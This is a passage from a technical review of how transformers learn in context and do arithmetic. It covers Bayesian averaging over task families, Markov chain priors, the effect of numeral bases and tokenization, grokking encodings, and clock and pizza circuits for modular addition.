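Models came close to least squares on the features for most of these feature sets, although wavelets required 24 layers instead of 12. The exception was a set of cosines of random projections of the input. Models handled inputs with one or four coordinates, but with ten they did much worse than least squares and barely improved after 15 examples. Least squares works as well in ten dimensions as in one, so this failure comes from the network or its training.

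Panwar and colleagues trained a model on rules built from 20 fixed products of coordinates, out of 210 possible ones, and then replaced some or all of the 20 at test time. Even when the test rules used none of the original 20 products, the model's errors followed those of least squares on those products. The model had stored its training function class in its weights as a prior, as in Hill and colleagues' experiments with restricted subspaces.

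In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) examined how transformers learn in context when the label is a linear function, with weights w, of features of the input. A randomly chosen neural network of one to four layers computed the features, and it stayed fixed while w changed between sequences. The transformers' errors consistently matched those of ridge regression on the features.

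The researchers then tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from each layer. Lower layers contained the features, first at the input tokens and then, less precisely, at the output tokens that followed. The ridge prediction emerged gradually in the upper layers. Deeper feature networks took more transformer layers to compute.

To test whether the upper layers do regression by themselves, Guo and colleagues took them from a trained model and gave them ordinary linear problems through a newly trained one-layer transformer. The combination was nearly optimal, while the one-layer transformer alone was no better than always predicting zero, so the transplanted layers must have done most of the regression. Ridge regression determines the answer for a given set of examples but not which layers compute it, so the location of the regression in the upper layers is a finding about transformers.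 The match was less close when each sequence could use any of several feature networks.

### Mixtures of families

When training mixes several families, the Bayes-optimal predictor averages their separate predictions:

f(x) = p₁ f₁(x) + p₂ f₂(x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the posterior probabilities of the two families given the examples. Panwar and colleagues tested this with ten-coordinate linear rules whose first weight was 3 in one family and −3 in the other. The remaining weights were standard Gaussian in both.

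When both families were equally common, the model's implied first weight started at 0 and moved to 3 or −3 as examples arrived. When one family was twice as common, the weight started at 1, which is the average of 3 and −3 weighted by how common each family was (3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3). In another test, the first coordinate of every example was zero, so the examples carried no information about the family. The implied weight stayed at its starting value however many examples the model received. A model that committed to one family after a few examples would not behave this way.

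*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports consistent results. Transformers trained on mixtures of families closely tracked the Bayes predictor for the mixture, and with enough examples they approached a predictor that is given the family in advance.

Panwar and colleagues conclude that a transformer need not recognize the task before solving it, because the averaging formula does both at once. This is true of the formula, but the network may still compute the posterior probabilities in a separate step.

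A difference in output scale caused one clear failure. On an even mixture of Gaussian and sparse rules, the model at first used least squares for both. The outputs had a variance of 20 under the Gaussian rules and only 3 under the sparse ones, so the sparse family contributed little to the loss. Giving both families the same output variance solved the problem. So did raising the share of sparse sequences to 87%, which made the two families contribute almost equally to the total variance (0.87 × 3 and 0.13 × 20 are both about 2.6). Longer training without a graded curriculum also worked. An ideal predictor would have separated the families at any of these settings, so scale affected what training found and how quickly.

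### A preference for slow waves

Neural networks often learn smooth functions before wiggly ones, so a transformer might also be biased toward smooth functions when several fit its examples. Panwar and colleagues tested this with sums of sine and cosine waves at frequencies from 1 to 10. A model trained on a single family, with all ten frequencies always present, showed no such bias. After two examples, its predicted functions contained every frequency at similar strength.

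They then trained a model on ten families in equal shares. The first contained only frequency 1, the second frequencies 1 and 2, and so on up to 10. This model did favor low frequencies when examples were few, because frequency 1 occurs in all ten families and frequency 10 in only one. When the researchers reversed the mixture so that high frequencies were more common, the model favored high frequencies.

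The preference in the predictions therefore just reflects the prior, but the difficulty of training does not. The model learned the reversed mixture much more slowly than the original one when the maximum frequency was 5, and failed to learn it when the maximum was 10. A model trained on a single family had learned frequencies up to 10, though with a curriculum that introduced them gradually.

### Occam's razor in Markov chains and regression

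Deora and colleagues ran a similar test with nested families. They trained transformers on an even mixture of Markov chains of order 1 and order 3. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols don't matter, so a model could use order-3 statistics for every sequence. Instead, the trained models used statistics of the same order as the chain that generated each sequence. A mixture of orders 1 and 2 gave similar results.

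A small calculation shows why a Bayesian predictor behaves this way. Suppose the symbol A has occurred ten times in a two-symbol sequence, followed twice by A and eight times by B. Under a uniform Dirichlet prior, an order-1 model gives this exact series of successors a probability of 1/495. An order-2 model divides the ten cases according to the symbol before A. If each group has five cases, one followed by A and four by B, the probability is 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900. The data favor order 1 by 1.8 to 1, because the order-2 model spreads its prior over cases in which the two groups have different successor probabilities.

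With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the ratio rises to about 5 to 1. Each additional history that a higher-order model distinguishes penalizes it by a similar factor, and these factors multiply. But if A always follows in one group of five and B always follows in the other, the ratio is 77 to 1 in favor of order 2.

The regression version compared rules that use all d coordinates with simpler rules that use only the first half. When d = 20 and the prompt contains 10 to 19 examples from a simpler rule, least squares can fit the data perfectly with either the first 10 coordinates or all 20, but the two solutions make different predictions. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the 10-coordinate solution. From the eleventh example on, the Bayes-optimal predictor assigns probability 1 to the simpler class, because there is zero probability that 10 coordinates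 would exactly fit outputs from a Gaussian rule that uses all 20.

Deora and colleagues describe this as an Occam's razor and suggest that it may be inherent to transformers trained on diverse tasks. Their control experiment limits this claim, because models preferred simple rules only when the training mixture included them, as the Bayesian account predicts. Models trained only on order-3 chains kept using order-3 statistics when given order-1 sequences, and regression models trained only on full-dimensional rules kept fitting full-dimensional rules to data generated by lower-dimensional ones.

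Other results from these experiments concern the networks themselves. As the share of order-1 sequences in training rose, models had more trouble learning order-3 statistics, and larger batches reduced the problem. Even nine-to-one prior odds hardly change the Bayes-optimal prediction for a long sequence, so this difficulty comes from training. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, needed far more capacity than transformers to select the right order consistently. When a transformer was given order-2 sequences, which were absent from training, its predictions fell between order-2 and order-3 statistics without clearly matching either.

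### Independent and hierarchical priors on Markov chains

The order of a chain does not determine how its transition probabilities relate to each other. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) compares two priors for chains of order 2, where each history consists of two symbols.

Under the independent Dirichlet prior, each history has its own random distribution over next symbols, so what has followed A B doesn't help predict what follows C B. The best estimate applies the counting formula from the first section to exact matches of the two-symbol history, adding a constant α to every count instead of 1.

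The hierarchical prior first draws a base distribution, then one distribution for each single symbol, scattered around the base. It then draws one for each two-symbol history, scattered around the distribution for the more recent symbol. The histories A B and C B therefore tend to have similar successors. If A B has occurred only once but B has occurred twenty times, a good predictor should use all twenty occurrences of B while giving more weight to the one that followed A. The posterior average that combines them this way has no simple formula.

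D'Angelo and colleagues showed that a single two-layer circuit can approximate both estimators. As in the earlier constructions for higher-order chains, heads in the first layer copy the previous symbols into each token. In the second layer, one head compares the current history with the history before each earlier symbol and weights that symbol in proportion to exp(β × number of matching positions). The predicted probability of each symbol is its weighted frequency.

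Suppose exp(β) = 3, and the earlier data contain one full match, followed by A, and four half matches, each followed by B. A then has weight 9 and B has weight 12, so B is more likely, with probability 0.57. As β grows, the full match outweighs the half matches and A's probability approaches 1.

The added constant α can come from a marker at the start of the sequence. If the head always gives the marker some attention, and the marker represents all symbols equally, this has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to every count.

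The researchers trained transformers on chains with five symbols. Under the independent prior with a marker, the second-layer head attended to exact matches and put the rest of its attention on the marker, which brought the model's predictions close to the Bayes answer. Under the hierarchical prior, the head also attended to half matches, even when a marker was available. These models beat every add-α formula tested. A hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers, one β for each place in the history, did as well as the fully trained networks. Standard transformers with feed-forward layers and normalization developed the same attention patterns as simplified ones.

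Under the hierarchical prior, the learned weights also favored matches on the more recent symbol. This fits the prior, in which histories that end in the same symbol share a parent distribution, while those that begin with the same symbol generally do not.

In these experiments, the prior determined the kind of estimate, and the models learned it. But the prior does not explain why models trained under the independent prior without a marker attended to half matches, which contain no information about the current history under that prior. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head without a marker has no neutral position for the attention it does not give to exact matches. Spreading some of that attention over other positions keeps a few exact matches from dominating the prediction, and the resulting predictions came close to the Bayes answer.

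### Testing under a changed prior

A model that has learned one prior should be less accurate under another. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on order-1 chains with 30 symbols and α = 0.1, so only a few symbols are likely to follow any given one. A single observed transition is therefore strong evidence. It raises the best estimate of that transition's probability to (1 + 0.1)/(1 + 30 × 0.1) = 0.275, compared with 2/31, or about 0.065, under a uniform prior (α = 1).

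With ordinary learned embeddings, the model was very accurate near α = 0.1, but its error rose considerably as the test chains became less sparse. Some increase is unavoidable, because even an ideal predictor for α = 0.1 would assign too much probability to transitions that had already occurred.

However, the prior does not fully determine the loss of accuracy. Lepage and colleagues also trained models that received new random, mutually perpendicular embeddings for every sequence. These models were slightly less accurate near α = 0.1 but deteriorated less at larger values. They also worked on chains with more than twice as many symbols as in training, whereas a model with learned embeddings has no vectors for the additional symbols. The models with random embeddings had more layers and trained for longer, but enlarging the other models did not improve their results.

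In another of their experiments, a model generalized beyond its prior. They trained it on a single transition table, randomly relabelling the 30 symbols for every sequence. The best predictor for such data would work out the relabelling and then use the stored table. But the model did about as well on new tables as one trained on a new table in every sequence, so it had apparently learned to count transitions instead. Counting predicts the training data less well than the optimal strategy but is much easier to compute.

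Some changes of prior do little harm. For regression functions of varying smoothness, *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) reports that errors stayed close to their original level after the test distribution shifted.

### Equally hard tasks learned at different times

The prior determines what an ideal model has learned by the end of training, but not the order in which a network learns it. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on four equally common families of sparse linear rules with 16 coordinates. Each family used a separate set of four coordinates. Renaming the coordinates turns any family into any other, so none is harder than the rest.

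In the main run, the loss for one family dropped abruptly at epoch 10. For the other three, it fell slightly then and again around epoch 40. The vectors in the fifth layer changed at the same times. At first the vectors for all four families overlapped, then those for the family whose loss had dropped abruptly separated from the rest, and finally all four groups were distinct.

To test whether the model used these differences, Han and colleagues replaced the vectors for one family with the average for another. In the middle stage, swaps among the three late families raised the error only slightly, while swaps between them and the early family raised it sharply. By the end of training, every swap between families raised it sharply. The model had first learned one procedure for the early family and a shared one for the other three, and later a separate procedure for each family.

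Chance seems to determine which family the model learns first. In two of three repeat runs, one family again improved before the others, while in the third all four improved together. With six families in 24 coordinates, the model learned one after about 100 epochs, a second after about 200 and the other four after about 300.

A late drop in the loss therefore does not prove that a task is hard. In the linear-attention model of Zhang and colleagues, the order of learning did depend on the data, because the model learned directions with more variance first. Here the data are symmetric, so the order must have come from the random starting weights or the random order of the training examples. A researcher who saw only one run could easily conclude that the family learned first was simpler. Repeating the run with other random seeds and plotting each family separately guards against this mistake.

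The opposite mistake is also possible. When Han and colleagues used eight families in two groups, with shared coordinates inside each group, all eight had the same loss curve, with one steep drop around epoch 5. Internally, the model had separated the two groups but never fully separated the families within them, and this incomplete separation was not visible in the loss curves.

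## Experiments that change how numbers are written

Writing a number in another base or splitting its digits into different tokens loses no information. Most experiments that do this use one fixed rule, such as addition, so they concern in-weights learning. Work on pseudo-random sequences is an exception because the model has to infer the rule from context.

### Addition with one token or several per number

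In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on addition and examined the embeddings they learned for the numbers 0 to 999. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which gives each of these numbers its own token and splits longer numbers into pieces of up to three digits. In the nine-digit version, the numbers to be added have one to nine digits, so many span several tokens. In the three-digit version, every number and every sum fits into one token. They trained on each version with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, and two random seeds per optimizer.

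Fu and colleagues took two measurements. One is the Fourier spectrum, which detects patterns that repeat at regular intervals. If e(n) is the embedding of n and N = 1,000, the power at frequency ν is the squared length of

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

A spike at ν = 1/10 means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers. The other measurement is a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives only e(n) and must give the remainder of n after division by T. Its score is Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

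κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

For remainders after division by 10, random guessing is right 10% of the time and gives κ = 0, while an accuracy of 55% gives κ = 50%.

On nine-digit addition, Muon and AdamW led to the same spectrum, with sharp spikes at the frequencies for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and probes recovered these remainders with near-perfect κ. On three-digit addition, the outcome depended on the optimizer and the seed. Muon produced spikes at frequencies unrelated to these remainders. With AdamW, one run generalized suddenly after a long delay and the other never generalized. The probes stayed near chance in all the three-digit runs.

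The explanation starts from what each output token has to be. When numbers consist of three-digit blocks, every block of the answer satisfies

c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000.

In 123,700 + 200,600, for example, the last blocks add up to 1,300, so the model must output 300 and carry 1. Because the models have tied weights, training them to compute sums modulo 1000 directly affects the embeddings. In the three-digit version, no sum exceeds 999, so the same examples would be equally correct modulo 1111, and training on them does not favor periods that divide 1000.

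Fu and colleagues reason that the task raises the power at period 1000 and its harmonics, and hence at the periods that divide 1000. This step is loose because, with 1,000 numbers, every frequency in the spectrum is a harmonic of period 1000. The combined power at these harmonics is therefore the total variation among the embeddings, which could be large without any spike at periods 2, 5 or 10.

The two versions also differ in digit count and in the number of distinct problems. Three-digit addition has only about 500,000 problems, which the model saw roughly 1,000 times each, while the supply of nine-digit problems is practically endless. Fu and colleagues held the digit count fixed by training on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One cuts numbers into three-digit pieces, and the other gives most numbers a single token. Only the first led to the spikes and the readable remainders. This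 rules out digit count as the cause, but the second tokenizer uses up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each one appears far less often in training. Three-digit addition modulo 1000 with single tokens would be a more direct test, since it would introduce the wrapping and change little else.

### Base 10, base 15 and base 16

If the periods come from the way numbers are written, changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases. In base 10, probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly, and in base 15 they could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

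Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If p and q have no common factor, a number's remainders by p and by q together determine its remainder by pq. Addition modulo 10 therefore splits into addition modulo 2 and addition modulo 5. For example, 7 and 8 have remainders 1 and 0 by 2, which add up to 1, and remainders 2 and 3 by 5, which add up to 5, or 0 modulo 5. The only digit that is odd and divisible by 5 is 5, the last digit of 15. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way. Base 16 does not split, because its factors are all powers of 2. For instance, 3 and 11 have the same remainders by both 2 and 8.

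The theorem fits the pattern but does not fully explain it. In base 16, the parity of a sum still follows from the parities of the numbers added, so parity would be a useful feature there too. For three-digit blocks in base 10, the modulus is 1000, which the theorem splits into 8 and 125, not 2 and 5.

Networks do use such a split when the encoding provides it. *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (Hwang, Bae and Lee, 2026) represents each integer as a set of points on circles, one circle for each prime in a list. Removing the circles for the primes that divide the modulus reduced accuracy by 0.60 to 0.92, while removing the others mostly had no measurable effect.

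### Spikes without readable remainders

Models that learn from ordinary text also develop periodic number embeddings, but for these models the two measurements give different results. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of 300-million-parameter model on about ten billion tokens of educational web text and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. They found the same spikes in published language models and older word embeddings. The spikes appear even without a model, when each number is represented only by how often it occurs in the text.

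In the probes for remainders by 10, however, κ was 85% for the transformer and 78% for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model with linear attention. An LSTM trained on the same text was at chance, as were the raw frequencies, although the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

A theorem by Fu and colleagues shows how this can happen. Sort the numbers by their remainder and average the embeddings within each group. The total power at period T and its harmonics,

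Φ_T = Σ_ℓ |F_(ℓ/T)|², with ℓ from 1 to T − 1,

equals N times the variance among these averages. If Φ_T is zero, all the averages coincide and the probe stays at chance, so a spike is necessary. (The theorem asserts this for every linear classifier, which is too strong, since a well-placed threshold can beat chance on groups with equal averages. It does hold for logistic regression, the probe in these experiments.) A spike is not sufficient, because the groups can have different averages and still overlap almost completely.

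A one-coordinate example makes this concrete. Let

e(n) = (n mod 2) + B⌊n/2⌋,

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. With B = 0, all even numbers lie at 0 and all odd numbers at 1, and a single threshold separates them. With B = 10, the numbers 0 to 5 lie at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. The averages of the two groups still differ by exactly 1, so the spike at period 2 is as large as before. But even and odd numbers now alternate along the line, and no single threshold does much better than guessing. In the LSTM, likewise, the variation within groups swamped the differences between them. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised its κ for remainders by 10 from chance to 39%.

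To find out which part of the text makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues changed the training data or restricted what the transformer could attend to. The spikes remained in every case.

| Change | κ for remainders by 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45% |
| Context of two tokens | 41% |
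| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29% |
| Every number redrawn at random according to its frequency | Chance |

The spikes thus depend only on the uneven frequencies of numbers in text, while readable remainders depend on the words and other numbers around each number. The optimizer had a smaller effect, and its direction varied by model. Muon gave a higher κ than AdamW for the transformer (85% against 72%) but a slightly lower one for Mamba-2, another recurrent model (77% against 80%).

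κ can be low even when the embeddings contain the information. The transformer's κ for remainders by 5 was only 64%, but the probe for the last digit was right 87% of the time, and the last digit determines the remainder by 5. A linear probe for remainders by 5 has to put 0 and 5 in one class, 1 and 6 in another, and so on, which is difficult if the embeddings keep the digits in each class far apart.

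Probes for remainders by 3, 7 and 9 performed near chance in these models, as one might expect from decimal notation. In larger published models, the probe for remainders by 3 reached a κ of 99.8% (Llama-3-8B), and the probe for remainders by 7 reached 84% (DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters). Decimal notation makes some remainders easier to learn but does not prevent models from learning the others.

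### Greatest common divisors

*Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) tested divisibility directly and found that the numeral base determined which answers a transformer got right. The four-layer models received two integers of up to a million, with one token per digit. They learned 13 of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100 in base 10, 38 in base 420, and only 2 in base 11.

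The mistakes were almost perfectly regular. Each model learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest one that divided both inputs. In base 10, the list consisted of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, together with those numbers multiplied by 5 and by 25. Two numbers with a greatest common divisor of 15 therefore got the answer 5, and two with a greatest common divisor of 7 got the answer 1. These divisors are on the list because divisibility by them can be determined from a number's last digits. The final digit is enough to determine divisibility by 5, for example, while divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits.

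Overall accuracy overstated how much some models had learned. About 61% of random pairs of integers have no common divisor except 1, so the base-11 model was right 62% of the time even though it had learned only two of the possible greatest common divisors.

In base 1024, which is 2¹⁰, the model learned the powers of 2 from 1 to 64. A network does learn to recognize multiples of 2, 4 and 8 in bases that are powers of a prime when the task rewards it, so the failure of the probes in base 16 is not a general property of such bases.

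The model learned some divisors unrelated to the base much later. In one run with base 1000, the loss was flat for 100 epochs, and then accuracy on pairs with a greatest common divisor of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs. Charton compares this to grokking, with the difference that the training data were always new, so the model had nothing to memorize first.

The base mattered less when the training data changed. The table shows how many of 100 divisors models learned under each of three training distributions. All the test numbers were drawn uniformly from the same range.

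| Base | Uniform inputs | More small inputs | More small inputs and more large divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 13 | 48 | 65 |
| 11 | 2 | 43 | 57 |
| 420 | 38 | 59 | 88 |
| 1024 | 7 | 71 | 90 |

In base 11, the number of correct divisors rose from 2 to 57 with no change in how the numbers were written. The base had determined what was easy to learn from uniform inputs, so the earlier result did not show a limit on what a transformer can compute in base 11.

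### Carries and the amount of data

A suitable base can also reduce the amount of data a model needs and so shorten the delay before it generalizes. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) reports experiments with transformers trained on one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. When the training set had enough distinct integers, the models generalized at about the time they fitted the data. With fewer, accuracy on new integers rose slowly over tens of thousands of training steps or stayed low.

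The threshold depended on how far a carry can travel. When 3n + 1 is computed digit by digit, each digit d receives a carry c of 0, 1 or 2 and passes on the whole part of (3d + c)/b, where b is the base. In base 6, the digit 2 gives 6, 7 or 8, so it always passes on 1. In base 8, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, so it passes on 1 if it received 0, and 2 otherwise. A row of digits whose outgoing carry depends on the incoming one can transmit a change in the last digit all the way to the first. This never happens in bases divisible by 3.

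Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted that the model would need fewer integers in those bases, even where their numbers are longer. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 400 distinct integers in base 6, 1,700 in base 12 and 2,000 in base 24, compared with between 5,000 and 7,500 in bases 2, 8 and 16. Replacing 3n + 1 with 5n + 1 shifted the advantage to bases divisible by 5, again as predicted. The model then needed about 470 integers in base 10 and about 10,000 in base 6. How easy a base is to learn from therefore depends on how it fits the operation. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) reported a compatible result in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*. They kept the base fixed and changed the carry rule, and found that the rule's structure correlated closely with how well networks learned to add.

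Every base eventually reached full accuracy in these experiments, but some bases did not in *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025), which studied the long Collatz step in all bases from 2 to 57. The long step starts from an odd number, applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves it until it is odd again. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17, 26 and finally 13. After about 300 million examples, accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in the best bases, which included base 16.

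The base affected how far a model got in a given amount of training, but models in every base learned in the same order, which was set by the structure of the problem. Accuracy rose in steps, and each step added a class of inputs that share the same final binary digits. These digits determine how many times the two operations repeat (for example, 7 is 111 in binary, and the first operation runs three times). The base-11 model had learned only the classes ending in 001 and 1011, which make up 37.5% of odd numbers, and its accuracy was 37%. The models in bases 15 and 17 both reached 81% accuracy, and on 98% of inputs they were either both right or both wrong.

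Gomezjurado Gonzalez also found that a probe could read the remainder of n divided by 16 perfectly from both a trained base-8 network and an untrained one with random weights, because the last two input digits already determine it. The probes that Fu and colleagues applied to single-token numbers avoid this problem, because a random embedding for 347 carries no information about the digit 7 and they tested each probe on numbers left out of its training. Their further tests on numbers of up to six digits are more vulnerable to this problem, because the last token always includes the last digit.

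### Digits in an in-context task

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, tested numeral bases in a setting where the rule changes with every sequence. Each sequence follows

x_(t+1) = (a·x_t + c) mod m,

and the model has to work out how to continue it from the earlier numbers.

Writing the numbers in a base that shares its prime factors with m exposes a pattern in their last digits. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence starting at 1 continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9. In base 4, the last digits are 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, which repeat every four steps. In base 3, they are 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, which do not repeat this way.

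Tao and colleagues trained six-layer models on many different moduli and tested them on new ones. As the modulus grew, the models needed more numbers in the context to reach 60% accuracy, but this requirement grew more slowly for moduli that were powers of 2 when the base was 256 (2⁸) and for powers of 3 when it was 243 (3⁵). The choice of base therefore changed how efficiently the models used their context. Bases with the same prime factor can also perform differently. In one setting of a follow-up study, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), base 256 consistently gave worse results than base 64 (2⁶).

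In another experiment, Tao and colleagues fixed the modulus at 2048, or 2¹¹, and gave each number its own arbitrary token, so the tokens did not show the digits. A model with one layer and one attention head still learned to represent the numbers by their binary digits. Its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, because looking back 2^k places lets it copy the lowest k binary digits, which repeat at that interval. The Chinese Remainder Theorem cannot split 2048 or 16, so a network may learn remainders by powers of 2 without such a split if they help to predict the sequence.

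### Input encodings and the speed of grokking

The standard grokking task uses arbitrary tokens for the numbers modulo p. A circular encoding gives the network some of their arithmetic in advance by replacing x with

(cos(2πkx/p), sin(2πkx/p))

for one or more frequencies k. Adding numbers modulo p then corresponds to adding angles.

In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared four encodings for addition modulo 113, training a feed-forward network on a quarter of the possible pairs. With one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 in the number's position, the network memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking. Embeddings of the numbers from an OpenAI text model led to the same delay. With binary digits, accuracy on new pairs improved steadily throughout training. With circular encodings, the network fitted the training data and generalized perfectly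 at the same time. All four encodings keep the numbers distinct, so the delay depends on the encoding as well as the task.

Binary digits did not remove the delay for multiplication. With arbitrary tokens, multiplication is addition with the numbers relabelled. This equivalence does not hold with binary digits, because they reflect the ordinary order of the numbers, which the relabelling scrambles.

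Circular encodings made less difference in transformers. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) introduced a fast-learning transformer for modular arithmetic, and *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) tested the components of a version of it in 960 runs. This version starts from circular embeddings, rescales every internal vector to length 1, normalizes and enlarges the output scores, and omits weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The table gives results for addition modulo 113 with one layer. The averages include only the runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs.

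| Starting embeddings | Other settings | Runs that generalized | Average epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary, with weight decay | 2 of 10 | 44,100 |
| Circular | Ordinary, with weight decay | 8 of 10 | 28,550 |
| Circular | Ordinary, no weight decay | 0 of 10 | None |
| Random | Rescaled vectors and outputs | 10 of 10 | 1,240 |
| Circular | Rescaled vectors and outputs | 10 of 10 | 720 |

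Circular embeddings helped in both settings but were neither necessary nor sufficient for fast generalization. Another variant with random embeddings, rescaled vectors and weight decay averaged 660 epochs, so the small advantage in the last row depends on the other settings. These results may differ from those of Xu and colleagues because of the architecture, or because the circular values here were only initial values, which training could change.

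The fast configuration was also unreliable across operations and moduli. It generalized in all ten runs on multiplication modulo 113 and addition modulo 97, but in one of ten on subtraction modulo 113 and in none on addition modulo 59. Hampton and colleagues used the same frequencies for every modulus, which may explain the failure at 59. The success on multiplication is harder to attribute to the encoding, since multiplying numbers does not correspond to adding their angles.

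Researchers can also impose structure on the internal vectors without changing the inputs. Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that pulls together the internal vectors of selected pairs (a, b). The model generalized in 22 of 30 runs when pairs with the same sum were grouped, and in 14 of 15 when pairs with the same difference were grouped. It generalized in only 1 of 15 runs when pairs were grouped by the size of a and b, in bands of ten, and in 0 of 20 when they were grouped at random.

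This is compatible with the benefit of binary digits, which also convey size. The lower binary digits alternate regularly, and a network can ignore input digits it does not need, whereas Howe's extra term forces the internal vectors themselves to reflect size. The most reliable grouping matched (a, b) with (b, a), which requires no knowledge of the answers. All 15 runs generalized, at a median of 2.7 times the usual speed.

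## Circuits found when symbols have fixed or changing meanings

Networks that receive arbitrary tokens for numbers often learn to encode the numbers as positions on a circle. They can do this when each token stands for the same number in every training example, because the token's embedding can then store its position. If tokens change meaning from one sequence to the next, their embeddings have no fixed position to store. Researchers have reverse-engineered networks trained in each setting and found quite different circuits (the parts of a network that together carry out a computation).

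### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113 and then examined its weights. The transformer had learned the circular encoding described in the previous section, which gives each number n the coordinates

(cos wn, sin wn), where w = 2πk/p.

The frequency k determines how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the coordinates of a and b according to the formulas

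cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c equals a + b modulo p.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, one step around the circle is about 51.4°. The number 5 lies at 257°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 lies at 206°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas give (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2. The candidate 2 has a score of 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 each score 0.62, and the other candidates have negative scores.

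With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbors 0.998, so the correct answer would barely stand out. The network therefore added the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbors about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The circuit also explains why grokking is delayed. It formed gradually while test accuracy was still low, and test accuracy jumped only later, when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

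### The clock and the pizza

Adding angles in this way requires multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a network does if its attention weights are constant, which makes such products harder to compute. They called the method above the clock and found evidence for a different one, the pizza, which starts by averaging the two embeddings to get their midpoint, which lies inside the circle.

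The four pairs of numbers that add up to 2 modulo 7 show how the pizza works.

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51° | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231° | 0.22 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the center, and doubling either direction gives 103°, the position of 2. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only an operation like the absolute value, which a feed-forward layer can easily compute. The score for a candidate c is

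|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, so the pizza algorithm works poorly when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. A network can compensate by using other frequencies, at which a and b lie closer together.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the embeddings of the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. They concluded that small changes in architecture and training can lead networks to learn different algorithms from the same data.

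### Whether the two accounts describe one algorithm

Two papers from 2025 disputed this conclusion. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that both methods are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6, so a neuron that follows this wave responds to whole remainder classes. Modulo 67, no wave groups the numbers this exactly, but a neuron still responds to a set of numbers where its wave is high. Combining several such sets singles out one answer, much as the theorem identifies a number from its remainders.

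This method needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that for p = 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.4 over every other candidate. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of p.

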